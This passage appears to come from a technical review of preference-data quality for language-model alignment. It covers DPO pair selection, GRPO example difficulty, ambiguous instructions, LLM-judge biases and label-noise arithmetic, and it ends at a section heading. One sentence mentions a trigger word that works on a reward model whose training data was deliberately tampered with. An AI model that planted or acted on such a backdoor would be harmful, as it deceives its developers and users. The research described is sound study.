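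| Pair | Score gap | Implicit margin | Gap minus margin | Alignment potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planet essay over garbled text | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Planet essay over metal essay | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Planet essay over short correct reply | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Wrong answer over correct answer | 6.2 | −5.5 | 11.7 | 0.7 |

Selecting by the score gap alone would rank the pair the reward model got wrong first and the trivial pair second. Selecting the pairs with an implicit margin closest to zero would not separate the essay pair, where the preference is arbitrary, from the pair with the short reply. Subtracting the margin from the gap would give the pair the reward model got wrong a very high score. Alignment potential ranks the pair with the short reply first, because it ignores the sign of the implicit margin, so a strong disagreement lowers a pair's score.

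This protection can also undervalue useful pairs. If the reward model had been right and the language model badly wrong, the fourth pair would have been well worth training on, but its alignment potential would still be 0.7. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4's judgments matched the labels more often with alignment potential than with simple subtraction, so the reward model seems to make mistakes often enough to justify the protection.

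The ranking also depends on β. If β were ten times smaller, the trivial pair's implicit margin would fall to 0.55 and its alignment potential would rise from 0.5 to 5.45. At very small values of β, the method ranks pairs by score gap, and at very large values it selects the pairs with the smallest implicit margins. The method also needs implicit margins from earlier training or a different reference, since every implicit margin is zero at the start of ordinary DPO.

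On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, training on the 40% of pairs with the highest alignment potential worked better than selecting pairs by either gap alone. Both datasets contained the models' own responses, so the result is weaker evidence about older collections such as the original UltraFeedback.

### Which pairs help which model?

The studies above mostly judge a pair by its gap. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* instead judges a pair by whether training on it would improve a particular model's performance on other pairs. It estimates this with an *influence function*, which compares the direction of the update from one pair with the average direction that would reduce the loss on a separate validation set. A high value means the two directions agree.

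They trained Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, divided the pairs into thirds by influence, and continued training on each third separately. Training on low-influence pairs made performance on new pairs worse. High-influence pairs helped at first, but the loss on new pairs later rose even as the average margin kept growing, probably because a few margins became very large while many others shrank. Only the middle third gave steady improvement. They tested on only 300 new pairs and did not judge the models' written answers.

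Calculating influence for those 5,000 pairs took about ten hours with the 1B model. The researchers therefore developed a cheaper measure, LossDiff-IRM, which took five minutes. It combines two quantities:

- *Loss difference* is the pair's loss under the current model minus its loss under a model trained on the validation set. A positive value suggests that learning the validation preferences also helps with this pair.
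- *Implicit reward margin* is the current model's implicit margin on the pair.

Both measures tend to rise with influence, so the best pairs should usually have medium implicit margins. Qi and colleagues instead chose the pairs with the lowest margins. The combined method used 50% to 64% of the data and improved win rates by an average of 13.58% over training on all of it.

The researchers conclude that a pair can help one model and harm another. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding that models from 2B to 9B learned pairs in a similar order, because the same pairs can be hardest for two models that differ in how many pairs they can use. For example, a pair harder than 70% of the dataset would fall outside the best range for Gao and colleagues' 3B model but inside it for their 14B model. Selecting pairs for a 7B model with a 3B model also worked slightly less well than selecting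 them with the 7B model itself.

### Why hard examples work for GRPO

Hard examples have helped most clearly on tasks whose answers a program can check. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each instruction, and training favours those with rewards above the group's average. If all the answers are correct or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the group provides no training signal.

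If the model answers correctly with probability p, the chance that a group of G answers contains both successes and failures is

$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

If p is the chance that one answer succeeds, the chance that eight answers include both a success and a failure is 99% when p is 0.5, 34% when p is 0.95 and 8% when p is 0.99. It is also 34% when p is 0.05, so an instruction can be too hard as well as too easy. But training usually raises p, which moves hard instructions closer to 0.5 and easy ones further from it.

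Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, tested this by sampling answers from each model before training and selecting 10% of the instructions by success rate. Accuracy on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K improved by the following number of percentage points:

| Model | Easiest 10% | Random 10% | Hardest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
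| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 36.2 | 37.3 |

The hardest instructions did best each time, but they beat random ones by only 1 to 5 points. Most of the gap between the hardest and easiest instructions came from the easiest ones doing badly. For Qwen3-4B, 4% of training steps on the easiest problems had mixed rewards, compared with 34% on the hardest. The paper also reports an improvement from 33.3% to 40.0% on a harder mathematics competition, AIME 2025, but with 15 questions, that is one more correct answer.

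Wibisono and colleagues found easy pairs better for GRPO as well, which seems to contradict this result, but the two papers define difficulty differently. Pikus and colleagues call an instruction hard if the model often fails it, while Wibisono and colleagues call a pair easy if its two responses have very different rewards. A math problem that the model solves half the time is fairly hard by the first definition, but a correct and an incorrect answer to it form an easy pair by the second.

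## How do ambiguous and difficult instructions make automated scores unreliable?

Scorers make most of their mistakes on pairs that are close in quality, but the instruction can also cause wrong or arbitrary labels. This section treats four such faults separately because pairs affected by only some of them have a correct label that a better scorer could find.

| Fault | Example | Is there a correct label? |
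|---|---|---|
| Several readings | "Tell me about Mercury" | Only once someone settles the reading |
| Missing criteria | "What book should I read next?" | Only for a particular reader |
| A task the scorer cannot check | A long proof that may contain a subtle error | Yes, but the scorer cannot find it |
| Malformed text | "Summarise the article below", with no article | Sometimes, if the intention is still clear |

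*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* similarly distinguishes instructions that have several readings from those that lack criteria. It calls a task ambiguous if the instruction gives too little context to infer what the speaker meant, and vague if an important concept, such as "stereotype", isn't clearly defined.

Malformed text can be harmless, or it can cause any of the other faults. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "!! Three x 9 minus s3v3n EQ-uals ??". The answer is fairly clearly 20, but one response declined to evaluate the expression, the other offered an interpretation, and annotators disagreed about which was better.

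Instructions with missing criteria seem far more common than those with double meanings, such as "Tell me about Mercury." In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) sampled 3,580 queries from five datasets used to test language models and had GPT-4o label them, allowing more than one label per query. Only 1.9% had several interpretations, while 18.3% lacked essential information and 18.7% depended on opinions or values.

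### A score that averages over readings

An ideal score for an ambiguous instruction would average over the things a user might mean:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,q(y,z)$$

Here z is a reading of instruction x, p(z | x) is the share of users who mean it, and q(y, z) is the quality of response y under that reading. Suppose each Mercury essay scores 4 points for a user who wanted its subject and 0 for a user who wanted the other subject. If users split evenly, both essays average 2 points and tie.

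A real scorer returns a number without reporting which reading it used. If it silently assumes the planet, the essays score 4 and 0, and the tie becomes a confident label:

| Weight on the planet reading | Planet essay | Metal essay | Score gap | Probability of preferring the planet essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| 0.75 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.88 |
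| 1 | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 0.98 |

The essays are equally good in every row. The gap reflects only how heavily the scorer leans towards one reading.

Even a scorer with the right weights gives the wrong share of people who prefer each essay. If 60% of users want the planet, the second row implies that 69% prefer the planet essay, but the true share is about 60%.

A scorer that favors one reading can also reverse a label that does have a right answer. Suppose another response covers both subjects briefly and every user would give it 3 points. Its average score is 3, while each essay averages 2. A scorer that assumes the user means the planet gives this response 3 and the planet essay 4, so the response that serves more users is labeled as rejected. If this happens across many instructions, the trained model may learn to commit to the most common reading.

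Asking the scorer repeatedly does not help if it makes the same assumption every time. Banerjee and colleagues collected 32 votes on each pair, which reduces random variation but would not change a fixed preference for the planet. Using several judges has the same limit. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that averaging cannot remove an error that all the judges share.

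Some evidence suggests that language models have default readings. Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o answer queries without any information about the user, then had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how relevant each answer would be to different people. Gemini rated the answers most relevant to people in Western cultures, people with middle to high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults. This finding is tentative because human ratings of a small sample correlated with Gemini's at only 0.28 to 0.65. It also concerns how models answer rather than how they judge, although an LLM judge with similar training might well share the same defaults.

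### Scores that hide an unsettled question

When criteria are missing, scorers can identify the same features of a response and still disagree about its score. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes a Thai bar-exam answer that three human examiners marked 1, 7 and 8. The examiner who gave 1 point considered a missing legal provision decisive. The LLM judges also identified the omission but gave the answer 5.5, 6 and 5.5, close to the human average of 5.3. On their own, the judges' scores would suggest that the answer was easy to grade. This is a single answer, but it shows that automated scores can agree even when it is unclear what should be rewarded.

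*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where one rater could defend more than one rating. Raters usually must pick a single answer, which is called forced choice. The paper's alternative is a *response set*, in which the rater lists every answer that seems reasonable.

Forcing raters to choose one answer loses information. Suppose ten people must say whether a reply is helpful, and seven say yes. Seven may firmly think it helpful while three firmly disagree, or all ten may find either answer acceptable and seven happened to pick yes. Both cases produce the same votes, and Guerdan and colleagues prove that no analysis of such votes can recover which answers the raters would accept unless the task tells them what to do when several answers seem right, for example by offering a clearly defined "tie".

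They also measured how LLM judges handle such cases by asking for both kinds of rating ten times per item on 11 rating tasks. On the fluency of summaries, a judge that chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one 10% to 53% of the time, depending on the system. Two judges can therefore accept similar sets of ratings as defensible and still return different labels.

This makes it hard to choose a judge by checking its agreement with human labels. In the published version of their study, which used nine language models, Guerdan and colleagues found that judges selected by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than judges selected using response sets. The human response sets in these comparisons were simulated because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. The experiment also varies the question given to the rater but not the user's instruction,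 so it shows the effect of unclear grading criteria rather than unclear requests.

### Pairs on which people disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined two datasets in which several people labelled every pair. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Annotators preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where every preference was slight or a tie.

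The researchers then read samples of these pairs and sorted the disagreements into ten causes, often assigning more than one to a pair. Underspecified tasks, where the two responses address different valid interpretations, contributed to 20% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 22% in HelpSteer2, or roughly 8% and 5% of all pairs. Preferences about length contributed to 38% and 44% of the disagreements, and errors in the responses to 14% and 24%.

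How much of this to blame on the instruction depends on what we expect an instruction to specify. In one pair, the two responses to "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" are 356 and 53 words long. Zhang, Wang and colleagues count this as a difference in taste. Malaviya and colleagues list desired length among the things a query can leave out, which would make this pair a case of missing criteria.

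An ideal scorer would give the two responses in a split pair similar scores. To see whether real scorers do, Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested an LLM judge using the Arena-Hard instructions, along with several reward models. The last column below shows results for a reward model they trained to predict the annotators' combined scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Human labels | Judge names a winner (MultiPref) | Judge names a winner (HelpSteer2) | Average score gap (HelpSteer2) |
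|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% | 1.57 |
| Mostly ties | 42.6% | 51.9% | 0.86 |
| Split | 73.8% | 57.3% | 1.22 |
| Strongly split | 76.0% | 65.0% | 1.34 |

The judge recognised many of the ties, but it named a winner about as often on strongly split pairs as on pairs where people agreed. The reward model's gap was only slightly smaller on the strongly split pairs.

A small score gap is therefore a poor way to identify strongly split pairs. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues used small gaps to detect these pairs, ordinary reward models scored 0.40 to 0.49 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5. Reward models that predict a range of scores for each response did somewhat better, at 0.55 to 0.65. Discarding pairs with small gaps would remove many near-ties but leave most of the split pairs in the data.

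Some human disagreement, however, is about whether to call a tie rather than which answer is better. For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers, and the analysis used five of them. In 63% of disagreements between two annotators, one had called a tie and the other had picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed well. Some apparent ambiguity is therefore just a difference in how readily people call a tie.

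Judges also rate some sensible responses to unclear instructions lower than others. Using underspecified prompts from an existing collection, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that responses covering several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, while those asking the user to clarify averaged 6.94. In six ambiguous cases from WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, one of the models asked for clarification, and it lost five of the six.

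Clarifying questions score low because, however the instruction is read, they are of little use until the user replies, and a judge that evaluates only one turn cannot account for the later benefit. If such scores become training labels, clarifying questions will tend to be the rejected responses.

### Changing the instruction and keeping the responses

Comparing split pairs with other pairs cannot isolate the effect of an unclear instruction, because the responses differ too. Malaviya and colleagues avoided this problem by having LLM judges compare the same two responses with and without added context about the user. They used 1,881 queries that three language models all classified as underspecified. For each query, they described an imaginary user through about nine follow-up questions and their answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", the added context might be that the user has high blood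 pressure.

| Models compared | Agreement without context | Agreement with context | Win rates without context | Win rates with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 78.3% | 39.1% to 53.0% | 53.7% to 46.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 64.0% | 74.6% | 47.4% to 47.1% | 44.9% to 54.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 73.2% | 81.0% | 55.2% to 39.2% | 46.7% to 52.9% |

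The leading model changed in all three comparisons, although Claude had led by only 0.3 points. The responses did not change, so the added context probably explains the difference. Evaluators who saw context also cited style, tone or length less often, by about 5 to 7 percentage points depending on the setting.

Human judgments changed less. Agreement between people rose by 3 to 5 points, which was not statistically significant, and the leading model stayed the same each time. People judged only 100 queries per comparison, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

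The larger effect on LLM judges may have another cause. Nine answers about the user also serve as a checklist, and Malaviya and colleagues suspect that the judges explicitly checked whether a response met each item. The judges' share of ties fell from 6–8% to below 1%, which fits this explanation. Part of the gain in agreement may therefore come from having more items to check rather than from a clearer idea of what the user meant.

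The benchmark *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) applies the same idea to reward models. Zhou and Li generated four responses in clearly different styles to each of 1,097 requests, then had language models write, for each response, a new instruction that made it the most suitable of the four. One request was for a definition of armed robbery. The short, formal response best suited a new instruction to give a precise legal definition, while a longer, casual response best suited one about a safety workshop for teenagers.

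A reward model that ignored the instruction would rank the four responses identically every time. It would be right in half of the pairwise comparisons and would put the right response first in a quarter of cases. The best of the 24 reward models that Zhou and Li tested was right in 70.0% of comparisons and put the right response first in 49.3% of cases. A model that followed the instruction in 40% of comparisons and ignored it in the rest would also have a pairwise accuracy of 70%. DPO-trained models, scored by their implicit rewards, did worse. One based on Llama 3.1 scored 55.4% and 31.1% on the same two measures.

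This is good evidence about missing criteria because it shows how weakly reward models respond to criteria even when the instruction states them. For the original, generic request, they must score responses against a general standard of quality. The benchmark's weak point is that language models wrote the instructions and checked most of them, though Zhou and Li inspected a random 20% by hand.

The researchers also wrote two paraphrases of every instruction and counted a model's ranking as consistent only if the model ranked the four responses in the same order under all three wordings. This test is strict, since swapping just the two worst responses counts as a failure. But a model can pass it by ignoring the instruction, so consistency means little without accuracy. Among the models tested, reward models that return a single number tended to combine accuracy and consistency better than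 LLM judges did.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) also studies rewording, and describes a search for small changes that reverse a reward model's preference. In one test, the researchers repeatedly replaced influential words in the two responses with near-synonyms until the preference flipped. In another, they added a warning to the better response and a reassuring sentence to the worse one. The instruction stayed the same in both tests, so they reveal general scorer error, not the effect of changing an instruction. They also don't show how often ordinary wording causes a flip, because the method searches for flips. The study's only change to an instruction was a trigger word that works when someone has deliberately tampered with the reward model's training data.

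### Questions the scorer cannot answer

A scorer has to return a score even when it cannot solve the task. The score can be thought of as combining an estimate of correctness with features that are easy to see, such as length, structure and a confident tone. If the scorer cannot determine which of two proofs is right, its correctness estimates for them are nearly equal, so the visible features determine the label.

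Suppose a correct proof deserves 4 points more than a flawed one, but the flawed one is longer and tidier, which earns it an extra 0.5. A scorer that detects the whole difference in correctness puts the correct proof ahead by 3.5 points. If it detects only a quarter of the difference, the lead shrinks to 0.5, and if it detects none, the flawed proof wins by 0.5. The error always favors the longer, tidier proof, so more votes would not remove it.

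Relying on visible features is generally reasonable. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) tested ten models that predict human preferences on HH-RLHF. All scored below 0.74, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding length, toxicity, signs of refusal and similarity to the prompt raised scores to as much as 0.84. Such features are informative in ordinary chat, so a scorer trained on it will learn to use them, but they become a problem when nothing else separates the responses.

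A scorer can also answer a question incorrectly and reward responses that make the same mistake. Suppose each pair has one correct and one incorrect response, and the scorer labels the pair by comparing both with its own answer. It solves 60% of the questions and labels those pairs correctly. On 25%, it makes the same mistake as the incorrect response, so it reverses the label. On the other 15%, it makes a different mistake, so neither response matches its answer and it chooses by style. If style favours the wrong response half of the time, about 33% of the labels are wrong.

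*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this pattern in data from HELM, a large collection of model evaluations. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. The overstatement was largest for models from the same company or family as the judge. This matters when a developer uses a judge to label responses from a model that is better at some tasks.

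*No Free Labels*, by Krumdick and colleagues, gives the most direct evidence on difficulty. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, the paper compared LLM judges with human annotations of 1,200 responses and found that the judges did poorly on questions they could not answer themselves. The judges agreed with the annotators much more when given high-quality reference answers written by people. The questions a judge can't answer may differ from the rest in other ways, such as clarity, but if unclear wording were the main problem, a correct reference answer would probably help less.

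Even when given a reference answer, a judge may grade by its own beliefs. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with incorrect ones and told judges to grade against them. Grading became much less reliable across a broad set of judges, because they often disregarded the reference. Their beliefs were usually right in this experiment, but the same tendency could make a judge reject a correct reference when its own belief is wrong.

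Other studies show that judges make mistakes but provide less evidence about the instruction. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) paired correct explanations with versions containing one planted error, on subjects such as medicine, law and mathematics. Most of their seven judges exceeded 90% on most measures. When the flawed explanation was padded to about twice its length, the best judge still chose the correct one 74 percentage points more often than the worst on 245 harder items. This suggests that some judges may rely on length when they struggle. However, the researchers picked these items because at least one of the judges got them wrong, which exaggerates the differences.

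When an LLM judge and a person score a response differently, agreement among people can help show whether the criteria are unclear or the judge is wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored 300 responses, and their scores correlated at 0.967 on average. When people agree this closely, unclear criteria are unlikely to explain a substantially different score from the judge, and the judge is probably wrong. When people also disagree with each other, a difference between the judge and one person's label is very weak evidence of a judge error.

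### How often noise reverses a label

The effect of random scoring errors is easy to calculate. The figures that follow are an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose each score equals the response's true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. The error in the difference between two scores then has standard deviation s√2, and the probability that the scorer reverses a true gap of Δ is

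$$P(\text{flip})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{s\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| True gap | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 39% | 44% | 47% |
| 1 | 8% | 24% | 36% |
| 3 | less than 0.1% | 2% | 14% |

If a scorer's error is 0.5 on everyday questions and 2 on difficult proofs, then for pairs of responses whose true scores differ by 1, 8% of the labels will be wrong on the everyday questions and 36% on the proofs. A single estimate of label noise for the whole dataset doesn't show this difference.

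The formula assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated. If a scorer overrates both responses by the same amount, the errors cancel and the comparison is unaffected. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the flip rate for a gap of 1 at s = 1 falls from 24% to 16%. The formula does not cover a consistent bias towards long answers or one reading of an ambiguous instruction, which can reverse the labels of nearly all pairs of a certain kind.

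### Large gaps made of noise

Noise alone can also produce what looks like a trivial pair. Suppose a model writes several equally good responses, so their scores differ only by random error. Choosing the responses with the highest and lowest scores still produces an expected gap of about 2.3s with 5 responses and 4.7s with 64. At s = 1, the Bradley-Terry formula converts these gaps to preference probabilities of 0.91 and 0.99, although the correct probability is 0.5.

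Small differences in quality hardly change this. If the standard deviation is 0.2 for true quality and 1 for scoring error, the best and worst of 64 responses have an expected score gap of about 4.8. Under the same normal model, only about 0.2 of that 4.8 reflects a difference in true quality, and roughly a quarter of the labels are wrong. Sampling more responses makes the gap much wider but the labels only a little more accurate.

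A rule that keeps the pairs with the largest score gaps can therefore favour bad instructions. Suppose the responses to a clear instruction vary in quality with a standard deviation of 1, and the scorer judges them with an error of 0.3. The highest and lowest scores among five responses will differ by about 2.4 on average. If the responses to another instruction are all equally good, but the scorer cannot judge them and has an error of 2, the expected gap is about 4.7. The rule keeps the second pair, even though its label is random.

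A large score gap can thus mean that one response is much better, that the scorer favours one reading of the instruction, or that the scorer is guessing. LLM judges can also exaggerate real differences. In *EuroExec* (2026), a study of business decisions, DeepSeek v4-Pro rated the best models higher and the worst models lower than people did. Its scores correlated strongly with human scores, partly because the judge's scores were more spread out.

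However, some evidence suggests that extreme scores are the most reliable. In *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) generated ten answers to each of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval and compared reward-model scores with the results of running the code. They repeated this ten times. Responses with high or low rewards performed consistently across the repetitions, while those with middling rewards varied more.

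They then measured how well a linear fit to the rewards predicted actual success. R² was 0.886 for all responses, 0.952 for only the best and worst of each set, and 0.454 for only the highest-scoring responses. They report that using filters of this kind during reinforcement learning improved results by 7.9% on HumanEval and 10.0% on a harder set of contest problems.

Part of this pattern would appear with any scorer, because success rates near 0% or 100% vary less between samples than rates near 50%, and R² tends to rise when the data cover a wider range of rewards. The researchers also averaged responses with similar rewards before calculating R², so the R² values overstate how accurate a single score is.

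Their results are still consistent with the arithmetic. Programs either pass their tests or fail, so ten attempts at a problem often include real successes and real failures, and the highest- and lowest-scored attempts tend to be one of each. If all ten attempts are correct, or all are wrong in the same way, the best and worst scores differ only because of scoring error and the visible features of the code.

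## How can doubtful labels be found and handled?

A large gap between two responses' scores can come from a real difference in quality or from a scorer that is guessing. One score per response doesn't show which, but scoring the same responses again often does. In the invented example below, an LLM judge with some randomness in its output scores each response four times on a scale from 0 to 9, and a second judge scores each response once.

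| Instruction | Responses | Scores of the first | Scores of the second | Average gap | Standard error | Second judge's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Describe the planet Mercury" (trivial) | Essay, garbled text | 9, 9, 8, 9 | 1, 1, 1, 2 | 7.5 | 0.35 | 7 |
| "Tell me about Mercury" (ambiguous) | Planet essay, metal essay | 9, 4, 8, 5 | 5, 8, 4, 8 | 0.25 | 1.57 | −3 |
| "Why does Mercury have almost no air?" (useful) | Correct explanation, fluent explanation with one mistake | 8, 7, 8, 8 | 6, 6, 5, 6 | 2.0 | 0.35 | 1 |

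The standard error shows how far the average gap might be off by chance. It equals √((s₁² + s₂²)/4), where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets of four scores. The useful pair's gap is moderate but almost six times its standard error. On the ambiguous pair, the judge seems to switch between the two readings, and the average gap is much smaller than its standard error. With only the first score for each response, this pair would have had a gap of 4, which looks like a clearer preference than the useful pair's gap of 2.

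Averaging k scores divides the random error by √k. In the earlier label-flip calculation, a scorer with an error of 2 reverses 36% of pairs whose true gap is 1. Averaging four scores would lower this to 24%, and averaging sixteen to 8%.

Repeated scoring cannot reveal a mistake that the scorer makes every time. If the judge always interpreted "Mercury" as the planet, it might give the planet essay 9, 9, 8, 9 and the metal essay 4, 4, 5, 4. The average gap would be 4.5 with a standard error of 0.35, so the label would look certain even though it was arbitrary. Reward models are an extreme case because they normally return the same score each time for the same text.

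A second scorer can expose such mistakes if it does not make the same ones. Suppose two scorers each mislabel 30% of pairs, independently. They agree on 58% of pairs, and 84% of the labels they agree on are right. If they instead make the same mistake on 20% of pairs and err independently on the rest, with each still mislabeling 30% in total, they agree on about 83% of pairs, but only 74% of those labels are right. High agreement between two similar models is therefore weak evidence that their labels are correct.

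### The Alignment Data Map

Many datasets have only one score per response but several responses per instruction. The Alignment Data Map of Lee and colleagues uses these to give each instruction two coordinates, the mean and the variance of its n scores:

$$\mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i,\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\mu)^2$$

With two responses per instruction, the variance of the scores is a quarter of the squared score gap, so ranking instructions by variance gives the same order as ranking them by gap. With more than two, a single bad response can determine an instruction's rank. The four scores in the earlier Mercury example (2.0, 1.8, 0.5 and −4.0) have a variance of 5.9, which falls to 0.4 without the garbled response that scored −4.0.

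This variance is measured across different responses, not across repeated scores of one response, so it mixes real differences between responses with scorer noise. Lee and colleagues read high variance as a sign that the preference is trivial. They expected the best training data to have a high mean and a low variance, because the choice is then between good responses that are hard to tell apart.

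To test this, they had GPT-4o write a reference answer to each UltraFeedback instruction and scored the existing responses by their similarity to it. They set aside the third of the instructions with the highest variance, then split the rest into halves by mean score. Training used the dataset's original labels. Llama-3-8B reached these win rates on AlpacaEval:

| Training data | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
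| None | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Random third | 13.5% | 4.9% |
| High variance | 8.6% | 4.2% |
| Low variance, low mean | 11.6% | 5.2% |
| Low variance, high mean | 17.7% | 25.2% |
| All | 18.2% | 17.5% |

The high-mean third roughly matched the full dataset with DPO and clearly beat it with SimPO. The SimPO result held when a reward model supplied the scores (a 27.6% win rate), but with GPT-4's ratings the win rate was 16.3%, slightly below the full dataset's. For Mistral-7B trained with DPO, all the subsets were within 0.6 points of each other.

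The mean seems to matter more than the variance. The two low-variance thirds differ only in their mean scores, and with SimPO the low-mean one did barely better than the high-variance third. Lee and colleagues did not split the high-variance third by mean, so the experiment did not test whether good instructions with widely varying responses would also have worked. The SimPO results also look odd, because training on a random third of the data barely changed the model. With so little data, the training may have been too short to have much effect, and the model may just have learned faster from the high-mean subset.

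Lee and colleagues also use the map's scores to look for wrong labels. For each instruction, they compute the cosine similarity between these scores and the responses' original ratings, and treat a low value as a warning. One flagged instruction asked for a short answer with no surrounding sentence. The response "LaVern Baker" followed the instruction and matched the reference, but was originally rated 2.75 out of 5, while a response that answered "Cher" and then added an unrelated question was rated 3.25.

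Cosine similarity can miss reversed rankings, though. If two responses were originally rated 4 and 5 and the new scores are 5 and 4, the order is reversed, but the similarity is still 0.98. Checking whether the two scorers rank the responses in the same order would catch more of these reversals. The training evidence is also mixed. On the 1% of UltraFeedback with the lowest similarity, replacing the original labels with labels from the new scores raised Llama-3-8B's MT-Bench win rate from 25.6% to 28.8% with DPO, but lowered it from 30.9% to 28.1% with SimPO.

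### Does more careful scoring give better labels?

He and colleagues tested several more elaborate ways of scoring and found that the simplest worked best. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored four responses to each ShareGPT instruction in six ways, and the resulting datasets had the same instructions and the same number of pairs. The averages cover five benchmarks:

| How the judge scored | Average after DPO |
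|---|---|
| No preference training | 34.03 |
| One response at a time | 43.45 |
| Two responses together | 41.47 |
| Two together, with an explanation | 41.75 |
| Two together, with general guidelines | 41.30 |
| Two together, with general guidelines and an explanation | 41.23 |
| Two together, with detailed guidelines and an explanation | 40.33 |

Scoring one response at a time beat the most elaborate method by 3.12 points, but guidelines explain only part of the gap. Scoring two responses together accounts for 1.98 points of the gap, and moving from general to detailed guidelines accounts for another 0.90. He et al. suspect that two responses at once overload the judge, and that a checklist makes it overlook qualities not on the list. None of the six methods combined guidelines with scoring one response at a time, so guidelines might still help there.

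He and colleagues compared a single score, taken from the judge's most probable answer, with the average of five scores sampled at a temperature of 1. The single score gave a model that was 1.9 points better on average. They suggest that random sampling adds noise.

That explanation is partly right. Averaging five sampled scores is less noisy than using one sampled score, but the single score in this test was not sampled, so it had no sampling noise. But a third method suggests that sampling noise was not the main problem. It weighted each possible score from 0 to 9 by the probability that the judge assigned to it, which gives roughly the average of a very large number of sampled scores. This also removes the sampling noise, but the method still did 1.4 points worse than the single score. The noise left after averaging only five scores would then explain about 0.5 of the 1.9 points.

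The rest may come from the difference between a judge's most probable score and its average score. Suppose the judge gives one response an 8 with probability 0.6 and a 4 with probability 0.4, and always gives another response a 7. The first response wins 8 to 7 on most probable score but loses 6.4 to 7 on average. If the 4 is a mistake, the average is less reliable. Many responses also tie on whole-number scores but differ by a few tenths of a point on average, so using averages could label a preference where there is no real one.

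This experiment repeated the scoring only to produce a better label. It did not use the variation among the five scores, which identifies doubtful pairs. A developer could label pairs with the single most probable score and still use the spread of a few sampled scores to decide which labels to trust.

### Dropping the pair

The simplest treatment of a doubtful pair is to leave it out. RAPPO, which Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Keep the Best, Forget the Rest*, propose as a small change to DPO, makes this decision during training. In each batch it picks out the pairs for which

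$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\le\tau$$

With τ = 1, these are the pairs where the reference model assigns the rejected response at least as high a probability as the chosen one. RAPPO discards the q pairs among them with the highest current loss.

In text generation tests, the version that discarded 4 pairs from each batch of 32 produced 2.3% toxic outputs, compared with 6.3% for DPO, and had an average reward score of 1.68, compared with 1.55. Discarding 8 pairs lowered the reward score to 1.64, still above DPO, and the highest score, 1.75, came from discarding 2 pairs from each batch of 16. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about helpful and safe answers, Zhu and colleagues report 34.8% higher helpfulness than DPO. Their harmlessness figure was 21.0% lower, which is an improvement only if lower numbers mean less harm.

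When the model and the label keep disagreeing, RAPPO treats the label as more likely to be wrong. This is reasonable if the model is competent and the scorer is careless. But DPO gives the largest weights to the pairs RAPPO discards, because the model disagrees with their labels. When those labels are right, these are the pairs that would correct the model. Zhu and colleagues themselves observe that well-trained reference models still misjudge many preferences.

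The threshold would also make most pairs with a much longer chosen response candidates for removal, whatever their quality. The probability of a whole response shrinks with every token, so a long response is nearly always less probable than a short one. If each token has a probability of 0.5, the ratio for a chosen response of 300 tokens and a rejected one of 100 is 2⁻²⁰⁰. Differences in length may also explain why changing τ from 0.8 to 1.2 hardly affected the results, since they would leave few ratios in that range.

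### Recording a tie

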